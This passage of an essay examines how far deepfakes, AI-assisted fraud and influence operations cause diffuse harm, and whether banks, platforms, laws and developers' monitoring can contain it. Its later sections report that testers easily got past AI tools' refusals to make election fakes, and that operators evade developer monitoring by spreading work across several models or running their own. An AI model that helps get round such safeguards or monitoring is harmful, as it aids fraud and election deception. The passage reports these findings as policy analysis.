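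Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, thinks such arguments overstate the role of technology. People have doctored photographs since the nineteenth century, but press photographs were good evidence because photographers and editors followed rules and lost their reputations if they broke them. Societies can repair such practices when new tools strain them. On this view, f in the formula depends on who supplies the video. It may be high for an anonymous account and remain very low for a broadcaster with a reporter at the scene.

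But social practices keep f low only if people rely on sources that are careful about the truth. People who choose sources by their politics lose that protection. In a civil war, for example, a warlord's supporters may trust the warlord's channel no matter how often it has broadcast lies.

Some of the most important recordings also have no reputable source. In war crimes trials, the best evidence may be a clip that an unknown witness filmed on a phone. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers a commander who answers a video of an unlawful order by saying that somebody cloned the voice. This can help the defence even if the judges don't believe it, since the prosecution may still have to spend time and money showing that the clip is genuine. Courts have procedures and experts for this, as Habgood-Coote would expect, and they can examine one decisive clip carefully.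 But if defendants challenge every clip in an archive of ten thousand, some genuine evidence will probably go unused.

### When is distrust sensible?

In Fallis's formula, the right amount of doubt depends on how common convincing fakes really are. If f has risen to 0.02, viewers are right to give the video 56 per cent credibility. They get less information from video than they used to, but persuading them to trust it as before would only make them easier to fool. If f is still 0.001 and viewers believe it is 0.02 because of alarming headlines, they are discounting good evidence without reason.

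Tulin and colleagues' participants called 54 per cent of the items fake, close to the true share of half, but they had trouble telling which items were fake. Most ordinary news is true. Suppose someone reads 100 stories, of which 95 are true, and becomes 4 percentage points more likely to reject any story. On average, that person will reject about four more true stories and only 0.2 more false ones. Tulin and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which people were already better at recognising false news than at accepting true news, so urging people to doubt more may be addressing the wrong problem.

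Warnings about fakes can therefore cause some of the harm blamed on the fakes. In an American study cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that alarmist talk about disinformation lowered people's satisfaction with democracy and increased support for restricting speech. A warning helps if it teaches people which sources to check, or moves them towards better ones, as the German quiz apparently did. A warning that only tells people anything could be fake gives liars an excuse to dismiss real evidence.

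## Do people and firms adapt fast enough to keep the harm bounded?

People who hear that a voice can be cloned learn to hang up, and a bank that keeps losing money changes its procedures. If people and firms adapt soon enough, fraud and fakes may grow for some years and then level off, as earlier abuses of new technology did. This adaptation is probably the best reason to doubt that small misuses will add up to a catastrophe.

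### The case for adaptation

Kapoor and Narayanan, who reviewed the 78 election deepfakes of 2024, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse have to sit where the attack reaches its victim. A model can't distinguish a request for a marketing email from a request for a phishing email, because the rest of the scheme happens elsewhere. Developers would therefore have to either turn away honest users or help swindlers. The defences closer to the victim include email filters, browsers that block malicious sites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. Engineers developed these over decades against human attackers, and can adapt them to phishing emails written by AI.

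Defenders can use AI too. A firm can use it to search its own systems for weaknesses, with better access than any criminal has, and fix them before criminals find them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to invest in resilience instead of limiting who can have powerful models, since such a limit can fail all at once if a single model leaks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that resilience also matters for diffuse risks, and that their original essay should have made this clearer.

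They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. That doesn't reassure us about misuse, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change, as they point out in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute). For misuse, their argument depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

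Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort protective measures by where they interrupt an attack. *Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or more costly, for example by keeping staff contact details off the internet. *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for example by requiring a second employee to approve access to sensitive files. *Remedy* limits the damage afterwards, for example when a company has mixed false documents in with the real ones a thief steals. Their examples for election fakes are checks that a new account belongs to a human, labels showing where a video came from, and, in extreme cases, a rerun of the vote.

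Expected harm is the product of three factors: avoidance lowers the number of attempts, defence the chance of success, and remedy the harm per success. In the invented example of the gang of telephone swindlers, voice cloning tripled the takings. Cutting each factor by 31 per cent would cancel out that increase, because 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69 is about a third. Several mediocre measures can therefore reduce harm as much as one excellent one, as long as they are all in place.

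### Spam and stolen cards

In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that spam would be solved within two years. In December 2006, the New York Times ran a headline saying that spam had doubled. *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* quotes both and describes an arms race between spammers and the people who write filters. Filters did not discourage spammers much, because a spammer who has nine in ten messages blocked can send ten times as many at almost no cost. By about 2010, spam made up nearly nine-tenths of all email.

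The filters reduced how much spam people saw. In 2008, Kanich and colleagues, computer scientists who had infiltrated a spam network, counted 28 sales from about 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) put the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertised at about $200 million a year, and the cost to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, or a little over 0.1 per cent of the country's output. Gates was wrong that spam would go away, but most people can now ignore it.

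When chips made payment cards harder to copy, criminals moved to online purchases, where no machine reads the chip, and banks responded with software that flags unusual payments. Worldwide card fraud came to $33.4 billion in 2024, according to *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) in the Nilson Report, a trade publication. Cards carried $51.9 trillion that year, so fraud took 6.43 cents of every $100, down from 6.58 cents in 2023. Nilson's publisher gives AI much of the credit, though the figures can't separate its effect from that of other security measures.

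Nilson forecasts that card fraud losses will reach $48.5 billion by 2034, 45 per cent more than in 2024. It expects card use to grow faster, so losses would fall to 5.7 cents per $100 of card payments. Card payments would be safer, but criminals would have more money to spend.

Defence worked in these cases partly because a few gatekeepers could filter for everyone. A large email provider handles billions of messages, so when some users report one as spam, it can block the same message for all the others. A bank can compare a payment with millions of earlier ones. Defence also worked because the gatekeepers had an incentive to stop abuse. An email provider with a bad filter loses users, and card fraud costs the banks and merchants who can prevent it. The consumer group Which? reports that British banks almost always refund victims of unauthorised fraud, in which a criminal takes money without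 the victim's consent.

Australian figures show much higher rates of online card fraud where a gatekeeper's reach ends. In the 2025 financial year, online fraud on Australian cards fell to a record low of 75 cents per $1,000 spent with domestic merchants, but was $10.75 with overseas merchants, according to AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot*. Overseas merchants took 3 per cent of Australian card spending but accounted for 52 per cent of the fraud.

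### When the victim makes the payment

British banks are getting better at stopping unauthorised fraud. In 2025 they blocked £1.68 billion of it, or 70 pence of every pound criminals tried to take, according to Neopay's *UK Finance Fraud Report 2026*. The year before, the figure was 67 pence, according to TechRound. These figures imply that attempted fraud grew by about a tenth, from £2.2 billion to £2.4 billion. But losses fell by 5 per cent, to £703 million.

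Over the same year, losses to scams in which the victim sends the money rose by 19 per cent, to £576 million. FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* adds that investment fraud rose by 40 per cent, to a record £221.5 million. These increases followed a brief improvement. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* reports that the number of scams in which victims sent the money fell by a fifth in 2024, which the banks' trade body attributed to better detection and greater public awareness.

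Scammers seem to have shifted from attacking banks' systems to deceiving bank customers. When a customer logs in from her own phone and sends money to a new acquaintance, the bank sees the payment but not the weeks of flattery that came before it. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) reports that banks want technology and telephone companies, which carry those conversations, to share the cost. These companies are best placed to see the deception, but they currently usually lose nothing from it.

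| Misuse | Who could filter for everyone | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | A few email providers | Providers, employers and users |
| Card fraud | Card networks and banks | Banks and merchants |
| Scams in which the victim pays | Banks see the payment, platforms and telephone companies see the approach | The victim, or the bank where it must give a refund |
| Political fakes | A few social media platforms | The public |

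AI-generated fakes on social media have gatekeepers, and very powerful ones. What they lack is anyone who loses money when a fake gets through.

### Detection, call-backs and training

Some phones now run software that listens to calls for signs of a scam, such as a request for gift cards. Its value is harder to measure than a bank filter's, because a bank can count the payments it blocks, but nobody knows how much a person would have lost if she hadn't hung up after a warning. False alarms are also a problem because most calls are innocent. Suppose that one call in 200 is a scam, and that the software catches 90 per cent of scams and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other calls. Only about 31 per cent of its warnings would be right, and people would soon learn to ignore them.

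Calling back avoids this difficulty. If an employee who gets an urgent request from her boss calls him on a number she already has, the quality of the imitation doesn't matter. A personal question can also expose an impostor. In July 2024, a caller imitated the voice of Ferrari's chief executive well enough to worry one of his colleagues, but hung up when the colleague asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. A similar question might have prevented Arup's $25 million loss.

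Firms may have learned this lesson better than individuals have. Business email compromise, which a call-back should stop, cost victims who complained to the FBI $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Over the same period, losses to investment scams, which mostly hit individuals, rose from $3.3 billion to $8.6 billion. Banks have also become quicker at freezing suspicious transfers, so the difference doesn't prove that call-backs work. But a firm can require its staff to check every change of bank details, while an individual acting alone has nobody to enforce such checks.

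Training people to recognise deception has mostly had disappointing results. Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Gray and colleagues (2025) gave people five minutes of instruction on how to spot artificial faces. Among those with ordinary face-recognition skills, accuracy rose from 31 to 51 per cent, which is about chance level. Even this gain may be temporary, because developers go on to remove the flaws that people learn to look for.

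AI-detection software does better than people, but not reliably enough to settle a dispute over whether an image is real. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that detectors were better at recognising real images than at catching fakes, and that most missed changes AI had made to genuine photographs. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, gave five leading detectors 15 genuine photographs of the war between the United States and Iran. Ten of the 75 results (13 per cent) wrongly labelled a photograph fake, and six of those errors came from a single tool.

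Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of fake images and wrongly flags 13 per cent of genuine ones. If one image in 20 were fake, about three-quarters of the images it flagged would be genuine. A politician who wanted to dismiss a real photograph could also try several detectors and publish only a result that flagged it as fake.

General-purpose chatbots are less reliable still. ChatGPT failed to recognise 92 per cent of fake videos made with Sora, OpenAI's own video generator, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*. Google's Gemini also did badly on Sora videos, but it identified all five images NewsGuard tested from Google's own generator, even with the visible watermark removed, since recognising a hidden mark is much easier than guessing from the picture.

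### Labels that show where an image came from

The main scheme for marking images and videos is C2PA, a standard developed by technology and media companies. A camera or AI tool attaches a record to each file of how it was made, with a cryptographic signature that reveals whether anyone has altered the record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) explains that the standard guarantees little beyond this. Software can detect changes to the record and to some parts of the file, but not to parts that the standard excludes. A valid record also doesn't mean the content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) says that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer.

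The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot can remove it, and The Decoder found that saving a Sora video with a right-click did too. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends adding an invisible watermark, which carries less information but can survive long enough to link to a fuller record stored elsewhere.

Platforms have been a bigger obstacle to labeling AI-generated videos than the technology has. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), Washington Post reporters posted a Sora video on eight platforms with the record of its origin intact. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was altered or synthetic, in a description they had to click to open.

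In the same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169, or about a third. In March 2026 it repeated the test with more than 200 items. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months. Some of the remaining failures look easy to fix. Pinterest, for example, could read the records that OpenAI attached but not Google's, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*.

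Since August 2026, rules in California and the European Union have required developers of image and video generators to offer the public a way to check whether their tools made a file. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no such checker at seven of 13 companies. Of the other six, only one had a checker that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

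Partial labelling helps less than one might expect. If a fifth of the videos in someone's feed are artificial and the platform labels a third of those, 14 per cent of the unlabelled videos are still artificial. If it labels two-thirds, 8 per cent are. Viewers who assume unlabelled videos are real would be wrong less often than before, but they might also be less careful. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* takes a sensible approach, in which the company's checker gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

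Labels work best when the people making the content are willing to have it labelled. A propagandist can use a free model that adds no marks, or remove the marks that other models add. Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025) reports that tutorials on removing Sora's visible watermark appeared within a week of the app's release. Labels may be more useful for authenticating real footage. News agencies have good reason to sign their photographs and keep the record attached, and this would reduce the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake.

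### Speed, cost and who is left out

People took a week to get round Sora's watermark, while platforms took five months to get somewhat better at labelling. This difference in speed is the most serious objection to relying on adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues, who support adaptation, warn that AI may create problems faster than society can deal with them. They note that society took decades to act on smoking after the danger was widely understood, and that some damage might become permanent in the meantime.

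A simple calculation shows how much delay matters. Suppose that without new defences the harm would double every T years, and that today's defences fully cancel the growth in attacks up to L years ago. The harm then settles at a multiple of its original level:

harm = 2^(L/T) × original harm

If attacks double every year and defences lag by one year, the harm stays at twice its original level. With a lag of three years, it stays at eight times. If attacks double every six months, the same three-year lag gives 64 times. The harm is bounded in all of these cases, but 64 times today's fraud would be intolerable. To keep the harm tolerable, people and firms therefore have to adapt quickly relative to the growth in attacks.

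Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a smooth transition. They recall that teenagers could bring down leading shopping sites when malicious software first began to spread through networks, and that defenders recovered without governments restricting computers. They add that freely available models are only months behind the most capable ones, which gives defenders a short head start. They say governments have used that head start poorly, because resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation between agencies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current efforts to build resilience to AI "uneven and largely untested".

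Defence also costs money, and loss figures leave that out. Spam cost Americans about $100 for every dollar that spammers and their merchants earned worldwide. Stricter filters also turn away honest customers. American Banker's *Adyen says friendly fraud, AI pose threats* reports that half the merchants in data from Adyen, a payment company, said they had mistakenly declined legitimate payments. If fraud stayed at 6 cents per $100 for ten years while the cost of preventing it rose from 2 cents to 6, losses would be flat, but the total burden would grow by half, from 8 cents to 12.

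Protection reaches some people long before others. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among those still poorly defended. Even in Britain, according to Which?, the right to a refund for bank-transfer scams stops at £85,000 and doesn't cover payments to overseas accounts. In countries without refunds or good filters, victims bear the whole loss, and swindlers may turn to them as defences improve elsewhere. People in rich countries are exposed too. The United States has 26 per cent of the world's card spending but 42 per cent of the fraud losses, partly because Americans buy so much online.

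*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that efforts to build resilience must take account of where the harm falls. For diffuse misuse, this matters for safety as well as fairness, because the worldwide loss rate could fall every year while one small country came to resemble Albania in 1996, when pyramid schemes had drawn in much of the population.

### What failure would look like in the data

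The fraud rate is a better measure of whether defences are keeping up than total losses, which also rise when people spend more online. If card fraud climbed from 6.43 cents per $100 to 8 or 10 over several years despite better software, defences would be falling behind even in the best-protected part of the system. A drop in the share of attempted fraud that British banks block, now 70 pence per pound, would be an earlier warning because it could begin while refunds still protected customers.

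Another sign would be how long it takes to bring a new scam under control. New methods will always cause losses to jump at first. But if losses peaked after two years for one method, after three for the next, and never for the one after that, the lag in the formula would be growing and the harm would no longer be bounded.

Average losses are harder to interpret. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Payments and Fraud Monitor June edition 2026* (2026) covers British open banking, which lets people pay straight from their bank accounts through other companies' apps. It reports that the average fraud fell to £676 in early 2026 as cases became more frequent. Banks may be catching the large fraudulent payments, but AI may also have made it worthwhile to steal small sums from many more people, as we would expect if diffuse misuse were spreading.

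In the worst case, fraud losses could fall because people and firms had given up useful services. Losses would go down if old people stopped banking online, small shops refused foreign cards and nobody answered calls from unknown numbers. An assessment of adaptation therefore also needs to include how many people still use these services, how many legitimate payments banks refuse, and how many genuine calls from hospitals go unanswered.

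## Can existing law, platform rules and usage policies contain the harm?

Almost everything a scammer does with AI is already illegal under existing fraud law. Most newer rules therefore try to make someone else act: the bank that sends the money, the platform that shows the advertisement, or the company that built the model. Several countries have tried this with banks, with mixed results.

### Criminals out of reach

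The British government's 2023 fraud strategy said that fraud made up over 40 per cent of crime in England and Wales but received less than 1 per cent of police resources. About 70 per cent of fraud started abroad or had a link abroad. A detective in Leeds who traces a call to a compound in Myanmar can't arrest anyone there, and no prosecutor will seek an extradition over a stolen £800. The gang may have stolen millions, but each theft goes to a different police force as a separate small case.

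Police do better when they pursue the gang rather than individual thefts. In October 2025, American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with running scam compounds that used forced labour, and sought to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. The United Nations estimates that the region's scam networks take about twice that amount in a year, though much of the bitcoin's value came from a rise in its price. Prince Group denied wrongdoing. Cambodia arrested Chen in January 2026 and sent him to China.

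So a single case can do real damage to the trade. But this one took years and needed the cooperation of a government that had let the company flourish. Few countries can bring such a case, and gangs whose bosses nobody can identify have little to fear from one.

### Making the banks pay

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers who are tricked into sending money to a scammer. The customer's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. The receiving bank's share was the main change, because until then that bank had rarely lost anything by letting a scammer, or someone working for him, open an account.

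Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, found that these scams took about 21 per cent, or £73 million, less in the first year of the rule than in 2023. Losses per £1 million sent through the main payment system fell further, from £181 to £116.

This figure and the 19 per cent rise that the banks' trade body reported for 2025 can both be right, because the two sources date scams differently. The trade body counts a scam in the year the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day the victim paid. Many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 probably concerned payments from before the rule, because victims of investment fraud may take 18 months on average to report it.

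To make the comparison fair, the evaluation counted only scams that victims reported within six months. It therefore provides almost no evidence about investment fraud, which accounts for most of the AI-related losses reported to the FBI. This means the best evidence that such a rule works comes from the types of scam in which AI seems to matter least.

The pattern across banks suggests that the rule caused at least some of the fall. The five firms that had been receiving the most stolen money, relative to their size, cut their rates by 52 to 94 per cent, while the largest cut among the five that had been receiving the least was 23 per cent. In interviews, firms that had seldom refunded anyone before described new software and staff, and one said its chief executive had ordered a review because of the expected bill.

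But firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, because some of their bad luck doesn't recur. Losses were also falling before the rule took effect, and were 18 per cent lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*. Banks already knew the rule was coming, so it may have caused some of that early fall too. Because the rule applied to every bank at once, there is no comparison group to show how much it reduced losses.

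Some of the crime moved to payments abroad, which the rule doesn't cover. Losses on those payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If all of that increase came from gangs avoiding the rule, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also doesn't cover, rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they had been climbing since early 2023 and would probably have risen without the rule.

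Frontier Economics compared these gains and losses with the extra £44 million to £56 million a year that firms spent on prevention and paperwork. A simple count gives a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. After adding a guess at the scams not yet reported and subtracting the whole increase in foreign payments, the result ranges from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Fraud might well have grown without the rule, which would make the true benefit larger, but the calculated result is close to breaking even.

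Refunds helped victims more than they reduced recorded crime. Banks refunded 65 per cent of all losses, up from 54 per cent. For claims that qualify under the rule, PSR (2026) puts the share at 88 per cent, or £316 million in 18 months. Customers don't seem to have become careless, perhaps because only about a quarter knew the rule existed. But banks recovered just 16 per cent of the value of eligible claims from the accounts that received the money, so in most cases the fraudster kept it and the bank took the loss. Payment Expert's *UK’s APP fraud rules branded an ‘expensive refund mechanism’* (2026) reports that industry critics object to this.

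Singapore divides responsibility differently. Under rules that began in December 2024, banks and telephone companies have specified duties, such as sending alerts and blocking suspicious text messages. When a customer loses money to phishing, the bank pays in full if it neglected its duties. If the bank met its duties but the telephone company didn't, the telephone company pays. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss. This gives firms a clear reason to perform the specified duties but a weaker reason to do more. The rules also leave out scams in which victims make the transfer themselves, which made up more than four-fifths of Singapore's cases in 2024.

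Australia has gone furthest in spreading the duties across industries. Its Scams Prevention Framework, passed in February 2025, lets the government require banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. Victims are not refunded automatically, but they can seek compensation from a firm that broke its duties. The duties bind an industry only after the government designates it, and the detailed codes take even longer to arrive.

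| Country | Who has to act | Scam losses | Why the rule may not explain the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Both banks, through refunds | 21% lower in the first year than in 2023 (Frontier Economics) | The fall began earlier, and some fraud moved abroad |
| Singapore | Banks, then telephone companies | S$456 million in the first half of 2025, about an eighth less than a year before | Most scams fall outside the rule |
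| Australia | Banks, telephone companies and platforms | A$3.1 billion in 2022, A$2.0 billion in 2024 | The fall came before the law |

Australia's scam losses fell by about a third with no new legal duties in force. The government had opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in 2023, where banks, telephone companies and police share reports, and banks had voluntarily begun to delay suspicious payments. The threat of a law may have contributed to the fall. It may also be that sharing information quickly matters more than who pays for the losses.

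None of these countries has shown that it reduced fraud worldwide. A gang that finds British accounts harder to open can call Canadians instead, and no national statistic would record the move. The worldwide total matters more to the question of catastrophe than whether Britain broke even.

### Laws against political deepfakes

Political fakes are harder to deal with through the law because lying about a politician is often legal. By the end of 2025, more than half of US states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. Most of these laws require the fakes to be labeled, and some ban certain fakes in the weeks before a vote.

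California went furthest in restricting deceptive election content, but lost in court. One of its 2024 laws banned materially deceptive content about candidates for 120 days before an election, and another required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls sued after making a parody of a Kamala Harris advertisement that imitated her voice. In October 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He reasoned that false political speech is still constitutionally protected and that the remedy is usually more speech. The law allowed labeled parody, but the label would have filled the screen in Kohls's video. In August 2025, Mendez struck down both laws, the platform law because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

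A narrower law might survive a constitutional challenge. Judges have long allowed states to punish people who lie about when or where to vote, for example, because such a lie is closer to fraud than to argument. In January 2025, a federal judge refused to block a Minnesota law that makes some election deepfakes a crime, but did so for procedural reasons, without finding the law constitutional.

Even a valid law may have little effect. Since 2019, Texas has banned deceptive deepfake videos intended to harm a candidate, but only in the 30 days before an election. The law doesn't stop a campaign from running such a video throughout September before a November election, and some of the best-known AI-made ads of 2026 came from Texas. Labelling laws may also have little effect. Most of the AI-made ads researchers found in autumn 2026 carried no disclaimer, although some probably didn't need one.

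The fake Biden call of 2024 shows how enforcement goes when the culprit is American and admits what he did. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, which he said he would not pay. New Hampshire charged him with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all charges in June 2025. As with bank fraud, the authorities got their money from an intermediary, in this case the telephone company that carried the calls, which settled for $1 million.

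### Platforms that earn money from scams

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, including risks to elections and public debate, and to take steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide revenue.

The European Commission has been slow to enforce the Digital Services Act so far. It opened its case against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and imposed the first fine under the act two years later. X was fined €120 million for selling verification badges that misled users about who was behind an account, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstructing researchers. Misleading badges help impostors, but the decision wasn't specifically about fakes. The Commission also opened an investigation into TikTok's conduct in the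 Romanian election, eleven days after the court had annulled the vote. A fine imposed years later may change how a platform handles the next election, but it can't undo the harm to the one that prompted the complaint.

Scam advertising is a clearer test of whether platforms will police themselves, because they are paid to carry it. According to internal documents reported by Reuters in November 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, projected in late 2024 that about 10 per cent of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, which brought in about $7 billion a year.

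According to the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when its software was at least 95 per cent certain they were committing fraud. Below that threshold, it charged suspected swindlers more. If ten advertisers each have a 90 per cent chance of being fraudulent, none reaches the threshold, so all ten stay, and on average nine are swindlers. The documents also barred the team that vetted advertisers from costing the company more than 0.15 per cent of its total revenue.

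Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10 per cent estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements. He said that charging suspicious advertisers more was meant to make them lose auctions, that user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam advertising in 2025. Even if all of this is true, the incentive remains. A lower threshold would stop more swindlers but also turn away more honest advertisers, and Meta would lose revenue from both.

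A fine outweighs that revenue only if it is both large and likely to be imposed. In the documents, Meta anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion, a seventh of its annual revenue from the riskiest advertisements. The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act would be nearly $10 billion, based on Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. That would more than outweigh the advertising revenue if Meta expected to pay it, but if Meta put the chance at one in ten, the expected cost would be about $1 billion.

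Making platforms share the cost of refunds would work faster, because they would owe more with every scam. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on payment rules under which a platform that knew of fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate the bank that refunded the victim. Britain has so far chosen publicity, and the PSR plans to publish data at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets a formal consultation on the refund rule for December. However, Frontier Economics found that earlier league tables of banks' fraud losses had little direct effect on what the banks did, and no clear effect on where customers took their money.

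### How developers catch abusers

Political fakes don't lead to refund claims, so developers' usage policies matter more. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies publish policies that forbid fraud, impersonation and covert influence operations. They use software to scan conversations for signs of abuse, and investigators trace accounts that seem to be linked. The companies then ban those accounts and may warn other companies and the police. OpenAI relies mainly on its usage policies to address political persuasion.

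The Iranian operation that used fake reporters is the best-documented case of 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes how operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and to write to editors under seven invented names. The first article appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026. The operators also posted batches of social media comments, which almost nobody read. Some of the articles drew many more readers because the outlets promoted them. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that one outlet had nearly 2 million followers on Facebook.

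*Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces one column to the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida. The column came through PeaceVoice, a service that had supplied the paper with opinion pieces for years. The publisher found it thoughtful and didn't check who had written it. PeaceVoice had been deceived too, and has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions. Mina points out that the arguments in such pieces needn't be false. The deception was about who was making them, so checking the facts in every sentence could have missed it.

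OpenAI rated the articles 4 and the comments 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, where 4 means that it has broken into established media. A Russian operation in Latin America, described in the same OpenAI report, was the first that OpenAI had rated 5, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Its operators claimed to have sent a forged official email to schools in Lima about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a comment from a Polish member of the European Parliament. The scale doesn't measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, and OpenAI warns that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

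The policing in these cases is encouraging, but it was slow. The Iranian operation was publicly exposed fifteen months after its first article. In that time it placed about three articles every two weeks, which two or three human writers could have managed. OpenAI says both operations resembled those of the years before AI, with some of the work made easier. AI helped mostly by producing fluent English.

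In two and a half years, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert influence operations. Nobody knows how many it missed, because an operation that OpenAI fails to notice produces no complaint. Banks, by contrast, can work out what share of attempted fraud they stop, because customers report the rest.

What OpenAI notices depends partly on the operators' habits. The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it for the propaganda itself. Particle.news' *OpenAI Details Chinese State-Linked AI Operation Targeting Dissidents and Foreign Officials* describes a much larger effort, with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that came to light after a user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. The operation also ran other AI models on its own machines, and OpenAI would have had nothing to find if the user had edited the reports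 with those.

Banned users also come back. OpenAI exposed a Russian network called Stop News in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI banned it again, and this time the network was also trying to make videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that abusers increasingly use several models at once, so each developer sees only part of the work.

Fraud is even harder to catch through monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scam networks that the company banned for using ChatGPT to write messages that sounded more engaging and less foreign. These were organised groups with many linked accounts. A lone swindler who asks for ten friendly emails a week looks like any other customer who wants help writing emails. Monitoring is therefore better at catching organised groups than misuse spread across a million unconnected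 people.

Developers also need someone to report misuse to. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, which had passed warnings to technology companies. DiMolfetta found that federal cooperation with both companies and states had weakened before the 2026 midterms. OpenAI says it still shared what it knew about the Iranian and Russian accounts with the relevant authorities. But a company sees only its own service, so it loses a good deal when an agency that can see foreign networks stops sending it tips.

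### Do the chatbots' own safeguards hold?

Usage policies also affect what a model will agree to do. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested this by questioning popular AI tools on common falsehoods about American elections and then asking them to make fakes.

The safeguards held in text, where all six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about rigged voting machines and mass fraud, even under pressure. They did make small factual mistakes. In a separate test, ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found that no model affirmed misleading claims more than 4 per cent of the time (*Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, 2026). Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedged answers to about a fifth of the claims.

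Existing rules did not stop AI tools from producing fake election images, audio and video. Every tool the Brennan Center tested produced convincing fakes, according to Ahmed, who worked on the study. Some tools partly refused, but the testers easily got around those refusals. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, including some they had made themselves. Norden and Harris (2026) also conclude in *The Second AI Election* that people can easily get past the safeguards.

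The difference probably depends on whether the model is judging a claim or a picture. A false claim about voting machines is false whoever makes it, so a chatbot can contradict it and still be useful. A picture of a ballot box makes no claim until somebody posts it with a caption. A satirist or a teacher could use the same picture, so a developer who blocks it to stop propagandists also blocks them.

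Companies can strengthen their safeguards, however. When the testers repeated their image requests in October, ChatGPT consistently answered with cartoons where it had sometimes made realistic fakes before. OpenAI had also fixed an inconsistency in how its faster and slower models applied the same rule. Safeguards at two other companies had weakened. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's tool produced a forged official document of a kind it had refused in April, though with some garbled text. All this happened within about six months, without any change in the law. An update can remove a voluntary safeguard, and voters would have no way of knowing.

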